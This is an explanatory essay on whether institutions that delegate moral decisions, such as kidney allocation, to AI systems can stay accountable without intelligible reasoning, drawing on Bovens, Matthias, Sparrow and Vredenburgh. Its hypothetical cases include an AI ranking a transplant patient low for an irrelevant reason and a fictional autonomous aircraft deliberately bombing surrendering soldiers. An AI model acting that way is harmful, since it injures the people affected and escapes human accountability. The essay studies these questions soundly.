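# Whether accountable delegation of moral decisions to AI requires intelligible reasoning

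## What does it mean to delegate a moral decision and remain accountable for it?

Hospitals, welfare offices and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a treatment, a benefit or a job. These decisions are moral as well as technical because they settle whose claim comes first when not everyone can have what they need. An institution that delegates such a decision to an AI system normally still has to answer for it. Yet many AI systems reach their outputs in ways that the people affected, and sometimes the engineers who built the systems, cannot follow. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether an institution can remain accountable when it uses such a system. They disagree partly because "delegate", "accountable", "reasoning" and "requires" each have more than one meaning, and because "intelligible" means little unless one specifies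 to whom and for what purpose.

An invented case helps distinguish the meanings. A hospital network has far more patients who need kidneys than donor kidneys. It gives an AI system the medical records of everyone on its waiting list, and each time a kidney arrives, the system ranks the compatible patients. A transplant coordinator offers the kidney to whoever ranks first. One patient, who is 61 and has spent four years on dialysis, learns that a kidney she could have used went to someone else and asks the network why.

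The case is realistic. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Bhat, 2026) lists organ matching among the uses of AI that clinicians and researchers discussed in Toronto, where several speakers stressed that clinicians must keep oversight. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman et al., 2020) gives a few possible reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. The decision may come too fast for a person, as when a self-driving car is about to hit someone. It may be too small to bother a person with, like the choice of a single online advertisement, although millions of such choices add up. Or it may be hard to separate from a calculation that exceeds human ability. The paper puts kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors, in this last group.

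### Delegation, advice and fixed rules

A computer can help choose who receives a kidney without anyone delegating a moral judgement to it, and the present American system comes close to this. According to HRSA, the US health agency that explains the national rules to patients, each adult candidate has a score that estimates how long they would benefit from a transplant, based on age, time on dialysis, any previous transplant and diabetes. Each kidney also has a score for how long it should work compared with other kidneys. Lower scores are better on both scales. Kidneys that score 20 or less go first to candidates who score 20 or less. Children have priority for kidneys that score 35 or less, and patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys move up the list.

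If a computer applied those rules and the patient lost out, someone could briefly explain to her that the kidney scored 12, her own score was 45, and candidates with scores of 20 or less had priority for it. She might think the rule unfair, but people made the moral judgement in advance, when they decided that expected survival should count and that, for instance, the number of children at home should not.

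Taking advice is different again. Here the coordinator looks at the system's ranking, weighs it against what she knows of the patients, and makes the choice herself. Authority stays with her. Most of the public may prefer something of this kind: Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation, and 17 of them wanted cautious use of AI with significant human oversight. (Twenty is a small number, and the researchers chose interviews to get at people's thinking, not to measure opinion.)

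In the invented case, the network has delegated the decision, because the ranking settles who gets the kidney unless somebody steps in, and no one at the network specified in advance how the system should trade one consideration against another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, which involves accountability for outcomes, and does not normally count passing a simple step to a software subroutine. It also lists features of a task that affect how to delegate it, including how easily someone can check the result, whether anyone can undo it, and how far success is a matter of preference. A kidney ranking looks hard to delegate on all three counts, because the surgeon cannot take the kidney back and there may be no correct ranking to check the result against.

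So the network has delegated the judgment of how much expected survival should offset how many years of waiting. People weigh these factors differently. Half of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or other non-linear rules (for example, drinking might count only above a certain level), and four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, appear to weigh patients' characteristics more rigidly than people do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several models to make 14 choices between two hypothetical patients, 60 times each, and compared the answers with those of human participants in an earlier study. About 17% of the human answers went to the less popular patient, compared with between 0.2% and about 6% of the models' answers, depending on the model. The models mostly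 agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but where the patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, one model consistently preferred the patient with fewer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the choices were much simpler than real allocation, so the particular preferences may not matter now. But a system that does the weighing may still do it in a way that no committee chose.

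### What accountability consists of

People often use "accountable" as praise, to mean roughly "conscientious". Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this virtue from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which one party can hold another to account. The mechanism is what matters in the kidney case, since a hospital network might be full of conscientious people and still have no one who can hold it to account.

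*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an earlier article on European government, gives the standard definition of accountability as a mechanism. It is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor is merely volunteering information. They need not be formal penalties, since bad publicity can be enough. Publishing documents does not amount to accountability, because perhaps nobody in particular will examine them.

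In the kidney case the actor is the network, because software cannot pay compensation or resign. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same steps to AI. It also has the forum question a responsible party about the system, and it adds a final step in which the system changes as a result. The forum is harder to identify. It might be a court, a health inspectorate, a professional body or a parliamentary committee, and each would ask about different things. It is probably not the patient. Bovens allows for accountability to clients and citizens, but he doubts that it is always the full mechanism, because these groups often lack the power to judge and to sanction. So the patient can ask why without the network being accountable to her, unless she can take her complaint to somebody with power over it. The network might also satisfy an inspector completely with an account that the patient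 never sees.

Some steps of the mechanism need no explanation of her rank. A rule that makes the network answerable for its transplant list is enough to identify the actor. Such a rule helps because the ranking has passed through what Bovens calls "many hands": the developer trained the system, a committee bought it, other staff prepared the data and the coordinator made the offer. Treating the organisation as a single actor avoids the need to sort out each person's part, but it does not settle whether any individual deserves blame (when nobody seems to, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap). A regulator can also impose consequences, such as fining the network or making it stop using the system, without knowing why this patient ranked ninth.

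Questions and judgement are less clear. An inspector can learn a good deal from data on outcomes, and can also test the system from outside. Kun describes audits modelled on studies of discrimination, in which two testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord. An auditor could give the kidney system two records that differ only in ethnicity and compare the ranks. This would reveal unequal treatment but not its cause. Whether that is enough for a judgement depends on the forum's standard, and the law supplies some of these standards, including certain duties to explain. Without an explanation of the patient's own rank, the forum can judge whether the network tested its system properly and monitored the results, but not whether every patient's rank rests on relevant grounds.

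That leaves the duty to explain and justify, which Bovens defines as a duty to explain the actor's *conduct*. In the kidney case, this could mean two things. The network's conduct might be only its decision to adopt the system, which it can explain by pointing to trials, costs and the shortcomings of the old method. Or it might also include each ranking, because a body that delegates a decision must still answer for it. Bovens wrote about officials and public bodies, and his definition is compatible with both readings, but much of the argument about opaque AI depends on which one is adopted.

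### Reasons that led to a decision and reasons that support it

Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Maria Alvarez separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which someone acted. One of her examples is a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax would help to reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. But suppose the government introduced it because several ministers had invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks. Reducing obesity would still be a good reason for the tax, but it wouldn't be the reason the government acted on.

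Now suppose the network's explanation to the patient is that the other candidate would probably live nine years longer with the kidney than she would. If this is true and expected survival is a fair ground for choosing, she has a normative reason for the decision. But that reason may have had nothing to do with her rank. Perhaps the system put her low because her record came from a clinic whose patients did badly in the training data. She has little to complain of if what matters is that the kidney went to the right person, but a good reason found afterwards looks more like an excuse if it matters how the network treated her.

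It is an open question whether an AI system has motivating reasons, which belong to an agent who takes something to count in favour of acting. Alvarez also describes explanatory reasons, which can explain an action without having motivated it. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, while the fact that he *believes* her unfaithful explains the killing. One can ask for the explanation of a ranking in a similarly thin sense, by asking what in the record produced it, without deciding whether the system has motives.

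### Intelligible what, and to whom?

"The reasoning" behind the patient's rank could therefore mean at least four things. It could mean the system's internal workings, the numbers and operations that turn a medical record into a rank. It could mean the causes of this particular ranking, such as facts about her that would have moved her up if they had been different. It could mean the reasons that would justify her place. Or it could mean the system's general rules and track record: what its designers meant it to favour, which data it uses and how its past rankings turned out.

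Someone can understand one of these without understanding the others. An engineer could print out every number in the model and still not know why the patient ranked ninth. The people running the network could have excellent survival statistics without knowing what produced any single rank.

The audience matters as much. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that adequate understanding depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and why, so a materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things. In the kidney case, the relevant audiences are the patient, the coordinator who uses the system, an expert auditor and the public. Each has a different use for each kind of understanding.

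| | Internal workings | Causes of this ranking | Justifying reasons | General rules and record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | Little direct use without training | Spotting an error, such as a wrong dialysis date | Seeing why those facts should count against her | Knowing how the network treats people like her |
| Coordinator | Recognising a technical fault | Deciding whether to override the ranking | Being able to defend the offer in her own name | Knowing when the system tends to go wrong |
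| Auditor | Tracing how a record becomes a rank | Testing whether her postcode changed her rank | Comparing the system's priorities with the network's policy | Measuring errors and differences between groups |
| Public | A rough idea of what kind of system it is | Usually none, because her record is private | Debating which values should decide who gets a kidney | Judging whether the system should stay in use |

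The claim that accountability requires intelligible reasoning means something different in each of these sixteen cells, and a person can consistently accept some versions and reject others. Someone might hold that the public must understand the values behind the ranking, but that the patient need not learn what caused her own rank. Someone else might care most that the patient can find a wrong date in her record, for which she needs to know what caused her rank but needs almost no theory of fair allocation.

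There are also different obstacles to understanding. One is secrecy, since the company that sold the system may refuse to disclose how it works, or the network may withhold the other candidate's record to protect that person's privacy. Another is the audience's lack of expertise. A survival score that a kidney specialist reads easily may mean nothing to the patient until somebody explains it. The third is the system's complexity. Kun notes that neither professionals nor users can understand the inner workings of much present AI. Disclosure would remove the secrecy, and teaching or a good interpreter would help with the lack of expertise, but neither does much about complexity.

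Computer scientists have two main responses to complexity. They can build a simpler model whose decision process people can follow, which Keswani and colleagues call interpretability, or they can keep the complex model and explain its output afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation. Complexity mainly makes it hard to understand how a system works and what causes its output, but a system too intricate for anyone to follow can still have a record that a newspaper reader could understand.

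### What "requires" may mean

On the strict reading, intelligible reasoning is necessary for accountability. Without it, the network is not accountable for the patient's rank, however carefully it tests the system and however generously it compensates people. A single convincing case of accountability for a decision that nobody could explain would refute this claim. Even if intelligible reasoning is necessary, it is not sufficient on Bovens's definition, because the patient might understand perfectly why she missed the kidney and still have nobody to turn to who could order a correction.

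On a weaker reading, intelligibility is one good among several. The network might then give up some of it for more successful transplants or fewer mistakes, and the argument would be about how much to give up and who should decide.

Even on the strict reading, calling the network accountable may mean either that a forum can summon it and demand an account, or that the network can give an adequate one. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a lack of understanding does not necessarily remove responsibility from an organisation that was obliged to obtain the knowledge. A network that bought a system none of its staff can explain may therefore still have to appear before the inspector, even if it can say very little about the patient's case.

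## Who can be held responsible for a decision that nobody can explain?

The hospital network must appear before an inspector, but that does not settle whether anyone deserves blame for what its system did. Suppose the patient who missed the kidney presses her complaint, and investigators find that the system did rank her ninth because of her clinic, a small one whose patients did badly in the training data. Her own prospects were good, and she would have ranked first if the system had ignored her clinic, so she lost the kidney for an irrelevant reason. But the developer did not intend this, the committee that bought the system did not know about it, and the coordinator just offered the kidney to the patient at the top of the list.

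### The responsibility gap argument

The argument that nobody is to blame in such cases dates from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which describes how people normally divide responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it does not. If someone burns down his house with a candle, it is his own fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. Matthias thinks this is fair because responsibility depends on control. The operator can predict from the manual what the machine will do and decide how to use it.

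Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it sometimes finds one in a healthy person. A false diagnosis can do harm. Yet the programmer did the best he could, and no pathologist checked the result, because the system was meant for places without one. Matthias also thinks statistics do not help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run very close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will not make an error.

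Applied to the kidney case, the argument looks like this:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she knew enough about what she was doing and had enough control over it.
2. Nobody knew, or could reasonably have known, that the system would rank this patient ninth because of her clinic.
3. Nobody controlled that ranking, because the system worked out for itself how to weigh the records.
4. The system itself cannot be to blame.

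It follows that nobody is to blame. Premise 1 and either premise 2 or premise 3 are enough for this conclusion, because under premise 1 blame requires both knowledge and control.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI system, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army of the risk, or if the system has since learned enough to make its own choices (he compares them to parents whose children have left home). The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. Blaming the machine makes sense only if people could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that others could take seriously. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies should not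 use such weapons. Matthias is more resigned, because he thinks society cannot do without learning machines and that morality and law will have to find some way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

### Opacity and autonomy

Different features of AI systems support premise 2, which is about knowledge, and premise 3, which is about control. Matthias describes neural networks as black boxes because their trainers can test them but cannot read what they have stored or see what is missing. This opacity supports premise 2. He also describes systems that keep learning while in use, such as a lift controller that adapts when a conference fills one floor of a building. Its designers have to let it make mistakes because it learns by trial and error. This kind of autonomy mainly supports premise 3, although it also means that test results soon go out of date.

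Opacity and continued learning are separate features. An older "expert system" stores its knowledge as written rules, so people can inspect and correct even the rules it has added itself. Engineers can stop a neural network from learning once they have trained it, but it remains just as opaque.

Opacity hardly matters in Sparrow's example. He stipulates that the aircraft had reasons, such as frightening onlookers or avoiding the cost of guarding prisoners. If the commander could read a full and accurate list of those reasons afterwards, she would be no more to blame, because she still did not choose the target. Sparrow also does not think that unpredictability alone is an excuse, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. If he is right about fully autonomous weapons, explaining their decisions would not close the responsibility gap.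 *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single concept of a responsibility gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", which seems sensible because the two problems are so different.

The kidney system is much less autonomous than Sparrow's aircraft. The hospital network can freeze it, test it, overrule it or switch it off, and usually has some time to do so before a surgeon operates. So premise 3 looks weak here, and the case for a responsibility gap depends mostly on what people could have known.

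### Responsibility for acting on a recommendation

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) use the knowledge requirement to argue for explanations. They think a person should usually make the final decision, so that someone is directly responsible for it, but that this works only if the person can find out why the system made its recommendation.

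Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a manager who uses an AI system to help fill a senior post, and April, a Black woman whom the system marks down because of her race and gender. A trustworthy body has accredited the system, so Herbert reasonably believes it is unbiased and follows its advice. Baum and colleagues point out that people are responsible for an action only under descriptions they were in a position to know. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. In the same way, Herbert is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

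If an explanation showed Herbert that the system had relied on April's university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university is historically Black and become suspicious. He could then compare April with similar candidates. He might never be certain that the system had discriminated, but he would be able to know that following its advice could well be discriminatory.

Herbert's position is worse if he disagrees with the system. Suppose he had put April among his top three candidates, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. He can't tell which, so his decision is arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when the person already agrees with it, and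 undermines the person's responsibility when there is a real disagreement.

A recommendation can still be useful when it changes nobody's mind, because two judges who work independently and agree give some evidence that both are right. Baum and colleagues also accept that a good track record can sometimes settle whom to trust, although they add that success is hard to measure in a task like hiring. It is probably no easier to measure in kidney allocation. The bigger problem is that Herbert knows he is about to turn someone down on grounds he cannot check, and that is also a morally relevant description of his action.

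The same applies to the transplant coordinator. If she had no reason to suspect the system, she is not to blame for penalising the patient because of the patient's clinic. But if the patient's claim looked strong to her and she had the authority and time to ask for an explanation, she might still be to blame for passing the patient over without one. So the argument shows that she needs an explanation to be responsible for the particular wrong the patient suffered, but not that she is responsible for nothing.

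### Blame, liability and answerability

So far "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". Much modern discussion of blame goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which connects responsibility with "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. On this view, people are responsible when such attitudes towards them are fitting. Alrawashdeh (2023) notes in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* that it can be appropriate to resent a person who punches you, but not a cat that bites you. *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that the dispute over gaps is largely about how much these attitudes should matter, not about anything new in the technology.

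The philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes blame from answerability. As Baum and colleagues describe his view, answerable people can cite their reasons for an action, and this makes regret or pride about their judgement appropriate. Anger and gratitude, on the other hand, respond to how much regard someone showed for others. (Shoemaker's word for being open to anger and gratitude is "accountability", which is narrower than the relationship between an actor and a forum that Bovens had in mind.)

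Liability, by contrast, is a duty to pay for a harm or otherwise put it right. The law can decide in advance who has this duty. An employer commonly has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong and did not know what the employee was doing. Baum and colleagues mention a similar rule that makes a car's registered keeper pay for damage from its operation.

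Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, which is probably the weakest part of his argument. A legislature could make hospital networks liable for wrongful kidney rankings even if nobody understood the systems any better. A court would still have to decide which rankings were wrongful, and that might require investigating their causes. A compensation scheme could avoid this by paying without proof of fault. Matthias himself notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

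But compensation would not explain to the patient why she did not get the kidney. Sparrow thinks that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know both who was responsible and what their reasons were, and a payment provides neither. No one can be answerable for the patient's rank unless someone can state the reasons for it.

It is hard to identify anyone who could be held responsible for such a decision. Alrawashdeh describes a nurse who follows hospital guidelines and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and the woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, responsibility passes from the nurse to the people who wrote them, who can presumably explain why they treated young women as low-risk. In the kidney case, the coordinator can explain why she followed the ranking, the committee why it bought the system, and the developer why it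 chose the training data. But none of them decided that a small clinic should count against a patient, so none of them can give a reason for it.

This gap remains even if the law has settled who pays, and it depends directly on whether anyone can understand the ranking. But it matters only if the network has to answer for each ranking, because the network can fully answer for its decision to adopt the system.

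### Does the gap exist?

Many philosophers think that Matthias and Sparrow concluded too quickly that nobody can be blamed. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds and deploys an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is plainly to blame because she was negligent. Reckless or malicious people are also to blame. So a responsibility gap can arise only where everyone took proper care, and Königs asks defenders of the argument to identify careful behaviour that would normally deserve blame but does not when an autonomous machine is involved.

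Asking this question removes many supposed responsibility gaps. If the hospital network never compared the system's rankings across clinics, it was careless, and the patient can blame whoever was in charge of testing. Baum and colleagues reply that careful people may also fail to foresee a harmful output, since even a well-tested system can go wrong when features combine in an unusual way. The developer might even have built the least biased system possible. But this seems similar to a well-tested drug having a rare side effect, which people do not usually call a responsibility gap.

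Baum and colleagues distinguish April's case from that of Berta, a woman harmed by a natural disaster. Nobody contributed to Berta's harm, whereas many people built and used the system that harmed April, so it seems that April should be able to blame someone. They also argue that a manager who could face blame will take more care. The comparison may explain why April wants someone to blame, but it doesn't show that any of the people involved deserves blame.

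Himmelreich (2019) challenges the premise about control. He argues that commanders do control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and he takes steps towards the more general view that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The hospital network's medical director, for instance, decides whether the kidney system runs and under what limits. This is a good reason to hold the director responsible for the system's general performance, but it less clearly makes the director blameworthy for a pattern that no reasonable test would have revealed.

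Others deny that any gap would remain in that case. As Danaher (2022) summarises his view in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Daniel Tigard argues that if people can trace a harm to a human, there is someone to hold responsible, and if they cannot, the demand to hold someone responsible is mistaken. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly hold that either no one is to blame for the harm or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is how to control machines so that they pose no more than a morally acceptable level of risk.

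Königs does not rule out gaps entirely, but he argues that they would not be very worrying. Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), also reply to Sparrow that responsibility is not the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), objects that a responsibility gap that nobody should worry about makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This disagreement is mostly about words, because Königs defines a gap as an absence of responsibility that results from a machine's autonomy, and he says that if the definition also required the absence to be a problem, he would deny that gaps exist.

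Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and asks whether people can choose to fill them. The medical director could announce, before the system ranks anyone, that she will answer for whatever it does. Such a promise could oblige her to meet the patient, apologise, pay compensation and fix the system, and the patient might value all of this. But it would not make the director guilty of something she could not have foreseen, or give her any reasons for the ranking that she did not already have.

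### Should anyone want to close the gap?

Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps but argues that some of them are welcome. He focuses on tragic choices, where moral obligations conflict and someone has to sacrifice one of them. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she has failed the other. Danaher explains this with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man who believes he married on a Friday and then learns it was a Saturday drops the first belief entirely. But someone who spends the summer in Aruba can still wish to have gone to New York. Williams thinks that moral obligations are more like desires in this respect, so someone who sacrifices one can still feel its force.

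People can deal with tragic choices by denying that they are tragic, by accepting responsibility and living with the guilt, or by getting someone else to choose. Delegating to another person just moves the burden, as Danaher illustrates with the Facebook content moderators who look at traumatising material so that others do not have to. A machine presumably feels no distress, so delegating to it can reduce the total burden, but only if nobody insists on tracing the responsibility back to a person. Danaher thinks opacity can be an advantage here, because a system that shows exactly how it traded one value against another may hand the tragic choice back to people.

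Kidney allocation is close to his examples. On his view, the hospital network might reasonably tell its staff that nobody needs to feel guilty about the patient in ninth place, because no choice would have been fair to everyone. This seems humane, and it might also keep people from looking for a scapegoat.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who let a machine allocate a hospital's resources are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated them themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is separate from the decision that follows. If two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field, they are responsible for choosing the arbitrator but not for where the boundary goes. That seems right about blame. But an arbitrator can normally tell the farmers why the boundary went where it did, so the comparison does not support delegating to something that cannot explain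 its decisions.

Organisations may also call a choice tragic to escape responsibility for it. Danaher responds that they should discuss openly, in advance, whether the choice really is tragic and whether delegation is worth it. He also suggests social insurance funds for people who suffer serious unexpected harm.

These safeguards do not help with the patient's case. She lost the kidney because of her clinic, not because someone else had an equally strong claim. That was a mistake rather than a tragedy, but nobody can tell the difference if the system is opaque. Danaher says people should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs, but it is hard to see how they could be confident about the trade-offs in a system that hides them. In any case, a doctor can explain to a family why she treated another patient first without anyone thinking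 she deserves blame, so the network could spare its staff guilt and still give the patient reasons.

### Could the AI system answer for itself?

If nobody at the hospital network can answer for the ranking, perhaps the system can. Danaher mentions Christian List's proposal to treat some AI systems much like companies and other group agents, which can bear a certain kind of responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue against giving AI systems responsibility, whether or not they are conscious. Penalties influence people because people have a lasting aversion to things like prison and losing their jobs. A developer can design an AI system to respond to penalties, but someone can just as easily remove that response or delete the system's memory. Shutting down a faulty system may be a good idea, but Schmitz and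 Bryson think this no more holds the system responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

They also warn about "ethics sinks", responsibility gaps that people fail to notice because they wrongly treat something else as the responsible party. If the network told the patient that it had retired the AI for making a mistake, she might feel that someone had dealt with her complaint, although no person had answered for anything.

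Giving an account may be easier for an AI system than suffering consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) considers what software agents would need to account for their actions and answer questions about them. In its fictional example, a robot helping after an earthquake delivers supplies several hours late while injured people get worse. A human operator asks why it did not take the direct route, and learns that a rescue robot was in the way. The operator then asks why it did not request a new aerial survey before it ran into an obstacle. The robot answers that its rules allowed this only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator changes the limit to one hour and sends a drone with the supplies. When some of the operator's other instructions later cause drones to fail, a supervisor holds the operator to account too.

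This has most of the parts of accountability, including questions, a judgement and a remedy, and it doesn't require any robot to suffer. But it works because the robot had an explicit rule it could cite, and because everyone agrees that the supplies should have arrived sooner. The kidney system learned its priorities from data, so it may have no such rule, and people disagree about the right ranking.

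Schmitz and Bryson think that people can take responsibility for an AI system's work without understanding its mechanism, as long as they can check that it works correctly. For example, a person can read two documents and confirm that an AI system has found how they differ. A kidney ranking is harder to check this way when there is no agreed correct ranking. The network could test for a particular fault, for instance by changing the clinic on the patient's record to see whether her rank moves, but someone would first have to suspect that the clinic was affecting the ranking.

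A language model could write the patient a fluent explanation of her rank and answer her follow-up questions. That would help make the network answerable only if the explanation were true and someone at the network were willing to defend the reasons given.

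## Do the people affected have a right to know the reasons?

Suppose the hospital network finds out why its system put the patient ninth. It might still see no need to tell her. She wants to know, as most people would, but wanting an explanation doesn't entitle her to one, and explaining past decisions takes staff time that could go to patients. Philosophers who think she has a right to an explanation disagree about what the right is based on, and the answer affects what the network would have to explain and to whom.

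### Informed self-advocacy

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model to rate its teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex, and its developer kept the details private. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure that nobody could explain.

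Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares the teachers with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who goes to his execution without learning the charge against him. K. cannot obey rules he does not know, and he cannot show that he is innocent of an unknown charge. He and the teachers lack "informed self-advocacy", her term for being able to represent one's interests to people in power and pursue them within an institution. People who have this ability can have a useful say when officials make rules, plan ahead under existing rules, and get mistakes corrected.

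To show that this ability supports a right, she borrows an account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right is a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would. It must also impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.

Vredenburgh thinks the interest in self-advocacy is important enough to justify a right to know the reasons for decisions in institutions that are both hierarchical and hard to avoid. The people at the top of a hierarchy make rules for everyone else. They may abuse this power, and even if they mean well, they often do not know what the people below them need. This would matter less if people could leave, but nobody can opt out of the criminal courts, and someone whose kidneys are failing can hardly opt out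 of the transplant list. She argues that power over people who cannot leave is legitimate and fair only if they can learn the rules and have errors corrected. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies both threaten this, so her argument applies to both.

It is less obvious that people need explanations, rather than just evidence that something has gone wrong. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. The applications all involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and the friend's tip was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint with the US agency that handles such cases, even though nobody had explained the rejections to Behm.

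But Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. Someone might learn that an employer rejected her because of her credit score without knowing that employers use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether they are a good one. To challenge the decision, she needs to know why the employer thought her credit score was relevant. Similarly, if somebody showed the kidney patient a printout with the name of her clinic underlined, she still wouldn't know why the clinic was relevant.

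### What the network would have to tell the patient

Vredenburgh has in mind a general explanation with two parts. The normative part gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, and the causal part describes what people generally have to do to get the outcome they want. The explanation does not usually include anyone's motives or the causal history of a particular decision.

In the kidney case, the normative part might explain that the system ranks compatible patients mainly by how long it expects them to live with the kidney. It also moves people up for each year they have waited, although a large difference in expected survival outweighs a few years of waiting. The explanation would include the network's reasons, which might be that each kidney should do as much good as possible, but that people who have spent years on dialysis have a claim of their own. If the results of a patient's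 clinic affect the estimate of her survival, the explanation should include this and why the network considers it relevant.

The causal part would cover what patients can do that tends to lengthen survival after a transplant, and practical matters such as keeping test results up to date. It would probably be the less useful part for this patient, because she is 61 and cannot change her age. The network would not have to give her the numbers inside the model, the other candidate's records or a trace of how her data put her in ninth place.

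She would also have access to a free expert. Vredenburgh thinks that people should not have to become specialists in every institution that affects them. Her example is Indiana, where the state automated its welfare system and claimants received letters refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". They could no longer call a caseworker, who would have told them that they had forgotten to sign a form. In the kidney case, an adviser could go through the rule with the patient, compare it with her records and help her complain.

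These features are partly meant to limit the cost of explanation. An explanation has to be true and the patient has to understand it, but a simple account may leave out too much and a detailed one may be unreadable. The network could write a separate account for each person, but that would be expensive. Vredenburgh thinks general rules plus a human helper avoid the worst of these problems. The explanation can be post hoc, based on a simpler model that engineers have checked against the complex one. She also notes that various laws already require employers, lenders and public agencies to give reasons, which suggests that the cost is bearable.

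### Would this have helped her?

Vredenburgh argues that a general rule can answer a complaint about one particular decision, such as the patient's complaint about a ranking. The example is Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which the government used an automated system to accuse welfare recipients of owing it money. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Many of them had seasonal or irregular work, so this method overstated their earnings in weeks when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see why it was wrong about them and correct mistakes without any details of how the system had processed their own case.

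This works because the faulty rule was simple and somebody knew what it was. If the network had known that its system used clinic results and had said so, the patient could have objected at once. But in her case nobody knew, so a general description of the system would have left out the clinic results. She would have read that the network ranks people by expected survival and waiting time, and wrongly concluded that the others were likely to live longer than she was.

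The adviser would be more likely to discover the problem. Vredenburgh describes free experts as "collecting points", because they see many people's cases and can notice patterns that no individual could. An adviser who had helped a dozen patients from the same small clinic might realise that none of them had reached the top of the list, and could ask the network to justify this. American employment discrimination law works similarly. Bias is hard to detect in a single hiring decision, so an employer must justify its procedure if its decisions show a troubling statistical pattern.

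It would also help the patient to see the network's estimate of her own survival, because her doctor could then object if it looked much too low. Vredenburgh does not require this sort of detail everywhere, but she thinks institutions owe people more personal explanations when it is especially important to correct mistakes. She also distinguishes benefits, such as a job offer, from harms and entitlements. If a high-stakes decision distributes harms or entitlements, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. A kidney is hard to classify because no patient is entitled to a particular organ, but missing out on one may shorten her life by years. Vredenburgh relaxes the requirements for benefits partly because a single refusal usually matters less, so the stricter standard is probably right for kidneys.

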